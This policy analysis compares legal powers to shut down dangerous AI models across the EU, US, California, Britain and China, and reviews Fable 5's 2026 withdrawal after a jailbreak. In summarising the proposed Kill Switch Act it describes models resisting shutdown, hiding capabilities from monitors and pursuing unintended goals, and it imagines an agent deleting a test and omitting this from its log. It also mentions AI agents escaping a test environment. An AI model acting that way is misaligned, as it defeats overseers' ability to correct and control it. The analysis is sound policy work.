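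The procedural regulation lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the EU market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act, which means that the evidence suggests a breach before anyone has heard a full defence.

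This power is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency shutdown order for a model, but it requires an apparent breach, so it may not cover a company that followed every rule and still released something dangerous. Its legal basis is also open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and Article 101 authorises the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that a power to remove its product from the market goes beyond procedure.

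### The EU's powers over products

The AI Act treats models separately from AI systems, which are products built on models, such as chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 79* describes a second route for authorities when a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates the system and, if it breaks the Act, orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period the authority sets, up to 15 working days. If the company does not act in time, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system on its national market.

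National regulators normally use this route. Since 27 July 2026, however, an amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has given the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The AI Office therefore oversees the leading AI companies' chatbots, while national regulators usually oversee a start-up's product built on a licensed model. If a national regulator asks the AI Office to look into a system that the office oversees, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

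The amending law also gives the AI Office stronger powers than it has over models. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal offices during an inspection. It can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company ignores an order. It also has the powers in the EU's general product law, which allow authorities to make internet companies restrict access to a website when nothing else would end a serious risk. This power matters most if a developer refuses to cooperate, because the internet companies carry out the order. Customers could still reach a blocked website, for example by connecting through another country.

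Like the interim measures, the Article 79 route depends on a breach. The exception is "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, which authorities can restrict even if they comply with the Act. But a general chatbot is not usually high-risk, and the main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. That limit helps the Commission's argument that the rules apply once a model escapes from a test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the summer incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that argument, the Commission would not have to show that a research model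 was on the market.

The Commission has less clear power over a model that a developer uses only inside its own company. The preamble to the Act suggests that purely internal use does not usually count as placing a model on the market if it is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use its most capable model for its own research for months before the Commission had a clear power to withdraw it. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

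### What existing US law can reach

No US statute gives an official a general power to shut down a dangerous AI model. Several older laws could address part of the problem.

**Export controls.** The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before giving foreigners access to sensitive technology, even foreigners living in the United States. It used this power against Anthropic in June. Export law does not directly stop Americans from using a model. It also generally doesn't cover information that is already freely available, so it is a poor tool against open-weight models.

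**Economic emergency powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could use it to stop a US company from serving a foreign hacking group, but it is much less suited to a dangerous American model running on American machines. It also exempts most exchanges of information, which is partly why federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use it against TikTok in 2020.

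The Defense Production Act lets the US president require companies to put government contracts first and direct materials, services and facilities towards national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. The president could arguably use it to direct computing power away from a dangerous model, but a court might reject that use because Congress wrote the law to make companies produce things.

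The Communications Act allows the president to close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. It is doubtful whether a data centre counts as such a facility, and most AI emergencies would not involve a war.

Under procurement rules, agencies can exclude a supplier from government systems if they consider it a security risk. This could remove a model from the Pentagon within days and put commercial pressure on its developer, but it gives the government no authority over private customers.

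Regulators can also recall products, such as cars and medical devices, that contain a faulty AI system, but they cannot use those powers to withdraw the underlying general-purpose model from everyone else who uses it. Each of these laws is limited by its original purpose, so an official who needs to stop a model quickly has to find a law whose purpose covers the danger.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

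The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would replace these improvised measures with a single power. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to suspend particular users, stop the model from producing output, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would set the detailed rules and could change each year which companies are covered.

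The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
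- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The third and fourth triggers are very broad. If they are read literally, an agent that deletes a test it was supposed to pass and omits this from its log may meet both. The bill relies on the secretary to choose a response "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and officials would have to consider graduated measures when writing the rules, including slowing a model down, disabling one capability and moving users to an earlier version.

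The bill covers misuse much more narrowly. A model that helps a criminal may be working as its user intends, without hiding anything or resisting shutdown. Officials could then rely only on the second trigger, which requires that deaths or damage have already happened. They would also have to argue that it is enough that the developer did not intend the harm, even though the user did.

The bill's exemption for structured testing may not cover a repeat of the July break-in, although Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that it would. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out of that environment, though Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

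A company is also covered only if it offers its model to others. A laboratory that used a powerful model only for its own research would not be covered unless the secretary widened the definition. Anthropic's June framework would cover such a laboratory, even if it sold nothing, if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development and trained models using more than a set amount of computation (Anthropic proposes 10<sup>25</sup> operations).

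After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Department of Homeland Security would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary. Few other proposals provide for verification, the last step of containment.

A company that defies an American order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. That would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the fine would be about 15% of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine for that company would be $1.5 billion, which the American fines would reach after 75 days. Large companies could afford to resist for a while under either law, but the American government could also ask a court to order compliance.

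### Other proposals in Congress

The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that congressional sources saw a real chance before 2027 for only one AI safety bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing.

Other bills focus on the period before release. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing and would impose daily fines on those that refused, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

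In October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's own bill, which the company had circulated in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That test is harder to meet than the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seemed to want in June, when he called for legal authority to block dangerous models, with penalties that would rise for repeated violations.

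A court test can be quick, because American judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before the other side has had a chance to respond. The greater difficulty is what the government would have to prove. Anthropic's June framework follows California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a court applied that definition strictly, the government could fail to stop a model that was causing serious but smaller harm.

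### California

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in the means for a "full shutdown" before they began training any model that would cost more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, while smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

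Its successor, SB 53, requires safety plans and incident reports but drops the shutdown duty. An executive order that Newsom issued in September 2026 cannot restore that duty by itself, because a governor's order directs state agencies but does not give them new powers over private companies. The emergency-shutdown plan described earlier would therefore need legislation.

Congress could also stop California from acting. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework so far, but thinks that as written it would do more harm than good by overriding so many state AI laws. If Congress passed such a bill without a federal shutdown power, the country could have fewer ways to stop a model than it does now.

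### Which measures experts favoured

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), RAND researchers Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 US experts in AI technology and policy which legal measures would make an AI catastrophe less likely. The experts assessed 11 categories of measure over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions each round and can revise their views.

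The experts were not optimistic about most of them and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

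The panel's ratings give serious reason to doubt that a strong shutdown law will pass, but they are weaker evidence about whether such a law would work. The panel considered how to give developers better incentives in advance, not how to stop a model that is already causing harm. Its ratings also combined a measure's desirability with its apparent feasibility, so a good idea with little political support could score badly. The experts answered in January and February 2025, well before the June order and the July break-in. Some might now think restrictions are more feasible, though the slow progress of the bills in Congress suggests the panel was right to doubt quick legislation.

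The two most popular categories could still help with containment. Legal protection for researchers who report flaws would help officials learn of a danger sooner, whichever power they then used to stop it.

### Britain

In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* reports that several other MPs and the campaign group ControlAI also supported it. The government refused to adopt the amendment.

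Ministers would therefore have to rely on more general powers. The broadest are the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which the government did not use even for COVID. They let ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through disruption to health services, energy or communications. The regulations can ban activities and requisition property, so ministers could plausibly use them to shut a data centre. They must be necessary and proportionate, they lapse within about a week unless Parliament approves them, and they last at most 30 days at a time.

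Sobel's amendment would have made it clear that emergency regulations could cover an AI model. It would have made less difference to a model running abroad, for example in Virginia, because British ministers can make internet companies in Britain block a foreign service but have no direct authority over the machines that run it.

### China

China controls public AI services partly through registration. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. When providers find illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model and report it. They must also restrict or cut off users who break the law.

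Officials can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. They can also arrange technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. The Cybersecurity Law goes much further, letting authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves.

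The national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI safety alongside dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. A plan like this requires officials to prepare and assigns responsibilities. The power to suspend a particular service comes from other rules.

On paper, China's regime is the fastest of the main ones, because an agency can act without first persuading a court. It also gives a company less protection from a mistaken or political order. But the 2023 rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to them. The rules were not written for a model in a company's laboratory or for Chinese open-weight models that people run abroad.

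### From Friday to Monday

Suppose investigators discover that a criminal group is using an American company's hosted model to break into hospitals in Ohio, Lyon and Leeds. The model finds weaknesses in the hospitals' networks and writes the attack code. Nobody has died, and the damage so far is about $20 million. The company has closed the accounts it knows about, but the group keeps opening new ones. The company won't withdraw the model because other hospitals depend on it.

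| Authority | What it could order by Monday | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US government, existing law | Limits on foreign users, through export controls; a ban on serving named foreign attackers | No general power to make the company stop serving Americans |
| US government, if the Kill Switch Act were law | Anything from blocking accounts to a full shutdown | Damage is below $100 million and nobody has died |
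| European Commission | Interim measures to keep the model off the EU market | It needs evidence that the company broke the AI Act |
| British government | Emergency regulations that make internet companies block the model | They would not reach the machines if these are abroad |
| Chinese authorities | Blocking of the model within China | They have no authority over an American developer |

The U.S. government's legal options would depend on whether the attackers were foreign or American. An export order could cover foreign attackers, and if the company could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, it might have to withdraw the model from everyone. The same order would not stop American attackers. The government could still ask a judge for an emergency order against them, but it would have a weaker case for an order that cut off the company's lawful customers.

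The Kill Switch Act would not help on the Friday either. The model is obeying its users and hiding nothing, so officials would probably have to wait until ten people had died or the damage had grown fivefold. They could act sooner if the bill let the secretary respond to a credible and imminent risk of that much harm. The bill uses similar words about credible risk for the graduated measures that companies should be ready to take, but not for the emergency power.

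The European Commission could start by demanding information, but its procedural deadlines run from the next working day, so a deadline triggered on Friday would not start until Monday. It could issue an interim order sooner if it already had evidence of a breach, such as the company ignoring repeated warnings about the group. Acting under Article 79 would be slower because it requires an evaluation first.

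Even a swift European order might not protect the hospital in Lyon. It would stop the company from offering the model in the EU, but a group based elsewhere could still use it to attack French computers, and a British block would have the same limitation. The EU has a law designed for this purpose but controls only its own market. The American government has no such law, though it has authority over the company and probably over most of the machines that run the model. To stop the group from using the model anywhere, European officials would need the company to withdraw it worldwide or the American government to act.

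Officials could probably act fastest by phoning the company and asking it to disable the model's hacking abilities for all but a few trusted customers. They need no legal power to ask, but the company is more likely to agree if it knows they have the legal power to require it.

None of these measures would remove intruders already inside a hospital's network. TJ Marlin, head of the AI security firm Guardrail Technologies, told Computer Weekly that shutting down an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as establishing a presence on a target's systems. On Monday the hospitals would still have to find the passwords the group had stolen and the hidden access it had gained.

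## When governments have taken AI systems out of service

In June 2026, US officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, its newest public model, and telephoned the company first. Anthropic kept the model running until a formal order arrived, then cut off every user in the world that night. No other government action against a frontier model in use has such a full public record. Regulators in Italy, California and South-East Asia have stopped other AI services for reasons ranging from privacy to a pedestrian's injuries.

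### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who were using it to find and fix flaws in important software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

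*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an argument over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having links to China. According to a Washington Post report cited in the paper, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

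Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

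| Time in Washington | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, by their own account |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering |

A source on Anthropic's side told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without earlier warning, so the two sides disagree about what happened on Friday morning. The last time in the table comes from Willison (2026), a programmer whose script greeted the model about once a minute until it stopped replying. Anthropic therefore took 4 hours and 38 minutes to carry out the order, at least for that user.

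The sequence took about a day from Jassy's warning. But officials had little detection work to do because Amazon had brought them the evidence, and they didn't need to trace the model because everybody knew whose it was. They had also been arguing about Mythos for weeks. A government that first heard of a model when someone reported a flaw in it would probably need longer.

The 90-minute deadline passed at about 2:30 pm with both models still running. Anthropic withdrew them only after receiving a letter that threatened penalties, which is good evidence that a formal legal demand achieved what a request had not.

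Customers had no time to prepare. Developers' automated work stopped halfway through tasks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government's public case came mostly from David Sacks, since the Commerce Department gave no reasons. He argued that Fable 5 was Mythos with safeguards added, so anyone who got past the safeguards could use hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his complaint that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and then put its consumer product ahead of safety. The article also cites a Semafor report that the White House suspected a China-linked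 group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the request to fix code was only a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company was more worried about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once. Nobody had found one, although the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

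At the end of June, Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its first statement had not mentioned that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave other models the same task, and every one it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration.

If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take that ability away from attackers, who could have used one of the other models. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the tests covered only the examples in Amazon's report. A skilled attacker might have got further with the same trick. Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does the department's risk assessments. By Anthropic's account, researchers there tested the old and new safeguards and agreed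 that both were extremely strong. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, so this does not prove that officials were wrong to worry.

The published evidence favours Anthropic on the jailbreak. There is much less of it about the government's wider fear that Mythos-level abilities were spreading to unvetted people, because officials never published their evidence.

### Why a ban on foreigners cut off everyone

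The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which its export-control bureau sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. Kessler said the letters also don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. These shortcuts explain how the government could issue a binding order on the same day it made its demand.

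The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any "foreign person" access, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the United States as an export to their home country, known as a deemed export.

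Anthropic was therefore barred from serving a Canadian student in Boston, just as it was barred from serving a user in Toronto. It could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but that would not have cut off the student. The company faced penalties and had no time to build an identity check for what it said were hundreds of millions of people, so it switched off both models for everybody.

A company that already verified its users' identities could have kept serving Americans, which would have made the order a poor way to stop a dangerous model. Reddie (2026) acknowledges in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

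The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could block access to the model for some of the researchers needed to fix it.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

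The main dispute is over whether anything was exported. When somebody abroad uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export-control bureau itself said that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

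Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under the rules, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

The government's best reply is probably that some of the technology would leave the country through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts ordinary finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. That is a good legal answer, but it would not reassure an official who thinks distillation is much easier than recovering source code.

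Another theory, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some of Fable 5's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop or use hacking tools that export law already covers. This theory fits the law better, but it would justify blocking only those answers, whereas Lutnick's order also blocked uses such as translating a letter. To defend the complete ban, the government would have had to argue that the safeguards were too weak for a narrower order to work.

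Neither cited ground easily supports an order this broad. The military-intelligence rule applies to a fixed list of countries, but the ban covered users from Britain and Canada. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies.

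Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote that on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Later assessments were harsher. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

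No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the company dropped the case in early July, days after the government withdrew the order. The next company to receive such a letter could therefore refuse to comply and have a respectable legal argument, and a judge might suspend the order during the case.

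### How the models came back

Talks between Anthropic and the government stalled within days. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider currently impossible. Anthropic instead trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

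On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the public one. That makes sense if the government was concerned about who had access, because officials can vet a list of organisations but not hundreds of millions of people.

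Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

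The government had never published a test that Anthropic could pass to return its models to service. The two sides negotiated an end to the dispute, and officials obtained commitments about future models that no statute entitled them to demand.

The order probably also affected other companies. That same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the White House's request. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

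### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, halted ChatGPT in Italy by ordering OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people there. Ten days earlier, a software fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante acted under the EU's general privacy law, the GDPR. Besides the leak, it objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages.

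OpenAI blocked users in Italy within about a day. It could do this without affecting users elsewhere because the order depended on location, which a company can estimate from internet addresses. Anthropic could not do the same under the American order, which was based on nationality.

People in Italy could easily get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians used such tools more after the ban, and that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, kept working in Italy.

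The Garante then gave OpenAI a list of changes to make. The company added an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the original violations, and the company said it would appeal.

### DeepSeek in Italy, 2025

The Garante acted faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose chatbot became one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante, again relying on the GDPR, banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data with immediate effect.

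By then the app had disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's stores. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website still opened in Italy at first. South Korea's privacy regulator got more cooperation a few weeks later, when DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads there. Downloads resumed in late April after the company changed its privacy terms.

The Italian order also did not affect DeepSeek's open-weight models. This was hardly a failure for a privacy regulator, because a privately run copy sends no data to China. If the Garante had been worried about what the model could help people do, those copies would have made the order ineffective.

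### Cruise in California, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver, under state rules that allow an immediate suspension when vehicles pose an unreasonable risk to the public.

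The department took 22 days partly because it didn't have the facts. Officials said that the day after the crash, Cruise showed them a video that ended before the dragging. They said they learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. By the department's dates, it spent 11 days learning what had happened and another 11 deciding what to do.

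The cars were easy to stop once the department had decided, because Cruise owned and ran the whole fleet and nobody else had a copy of the software. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless service in other states, and it later recalled all 950 cars to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Grok in South-East Asia, 2026

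In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day, followed by the Philippines. The three governments relied on national laws on communications and online content. Malaysia's regulator had already sent formal notices to X and xAI and found their answers inadequate.

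These governments could act without xAI's cooperation by having local internet providers block the service. But people in Malaysia and Indonesia could still use Grok with a VPN or inside X, which remained available.

In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks later that month, and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February. The blocks may have helped force the change, but it's hard to say how much, because Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation at the same time and several other governments were threatening action.

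### Why the owners complied

| Case | Time from trigger to order | Legal basis | Who cut off access | What people could still use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 days after the data leak | EU privacy law | OpenAI | ChatGPT through a VPN |
| Cruise | 22 days after the crash | State vehicle permits | Cruise | No driverless Cruise cars in California |
| DeepSeek | 2 days after the regulator's questions | EU privacy law | App stores stopped offering the app | Installed apps, the website at first, and downloaded weights |
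| Grok | About 2 weeks after the images began to spread | Communications and content laws | Internet providers | Grok through a VPN or inside X |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | About a day after Amazon's warning | Export controls | Anthropic | Anthropic's older models and its rivals' |

A state can stop a hosted service quickly if the owner complies. OpenAI and Anthropic each took about a day or less to carry out an order, while officials usually took days or weeks to decide on one. In four of the five cases, officials used laws that were not written for AI. The exception was California, which had rules specifically for driverless cars, and Cruise needed the state's permission to run them.

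The companies that complied had strong reasons to. Anthropic had just filed to go public and faced criminal penalties. OpenAI risked a large fine and wanted to keep doing business in Europe. A developer with no staff, assets or paying customers in a country has much less to lose by ignoring that country's regulators. DeepSeek's answer to the Garante shows how such a company might respond, and a criminal running a stolen model would not respond at all.

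None of these governments faced an owner determined to keep its own hosted model running. If Anthropic had ignored the letter, officials could have prosecuted it, asked a court for an injunction or pressured the cloud companies that also offered Fable 5. Each would have taken longer than the few hours Anthropic took to comply, and the doubts about export law might have given the company a good defence.

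The systems did nothing to prevent their removal. Fable 5 did not copy itself to another company's machines before 9:59 pm or keep running in secret. Willison could check that it was gone by sending it a greeting, but this would not have revealed a hidden copy.

The regulators could also tolerate some evasion. If a few thousand Italians reached ChatGPT through a VPN in April 2023, the Garante had still protected most people's data. A model that can help somebody build a biological weapon is different, because the few people who get around a block may include the ones the government most needs to stop.

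## Would officials act in time? Past emergencies and crisis exercises

When governments stopped those AI services, most of the delay came before the order, while officials were establishing the facts and deciding what to do. Aviation, medicine and finance have older and better-documented examples of the same kind of decision. In the four cases below, the decisions took from minutes to years. All four are famous, partly because something went badly wrong, so they can show why a decision took as long as it did but not how often officials are slow.

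| | First sign | Who knew | Who could halt it | From first sign to halt | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx, a painkiller | Trial results, March 2000 | Its maker, then the US drug regulator | Either of them | 4.5 years | Disputed; tens of thousands of heart-disease cases on one estimate |
| Boeing 737 MAX | First crash, 29 October 2018 | Boeing and some US regulators | Aviation authorities and airlines | 135 days in the United States | 157 deaths in a second crash |
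| Knight Capital, a trading firm | Automatic emails from 8:01 am, 1 August 2012 | Nobody acted on the emails | The firm itself, or the exchanges | Over two hours, including 45 minutes of faulty trading | More than $460 million |
| The flash crash | Heavy selling from 2:32 pm, 6 May 2010 | Anyone watching prices | The exchange's software | About 13 minutes | A fall of nearly 1,000 points in the Dow, mostly recovered that day |

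### The Boeing 737 MAX

The first 737 MAX crash killed all 189 people on board a Lion Air flight. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both cases, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

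The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to ground the aircraft at any time between the two crashes. Eight days after the first, it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the software activated when it shouldn't. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*, an FAA review board met on 11 December and considered a forecast that, without a software fix, the MAX could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The agency expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of them between the two crashes.

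The decision looks reckless next to a figure of 2,900 deaths, but that figure assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and fewer than 400 were in service. One crash every two years for the full fleet implies a much smaller risk for a small fleet over the seven months until the repair, if risk rises in proportion to the number of aircraft:

0.5 crashes a year × (387 / 4,800) × (7 / 12) ≈ 0.02

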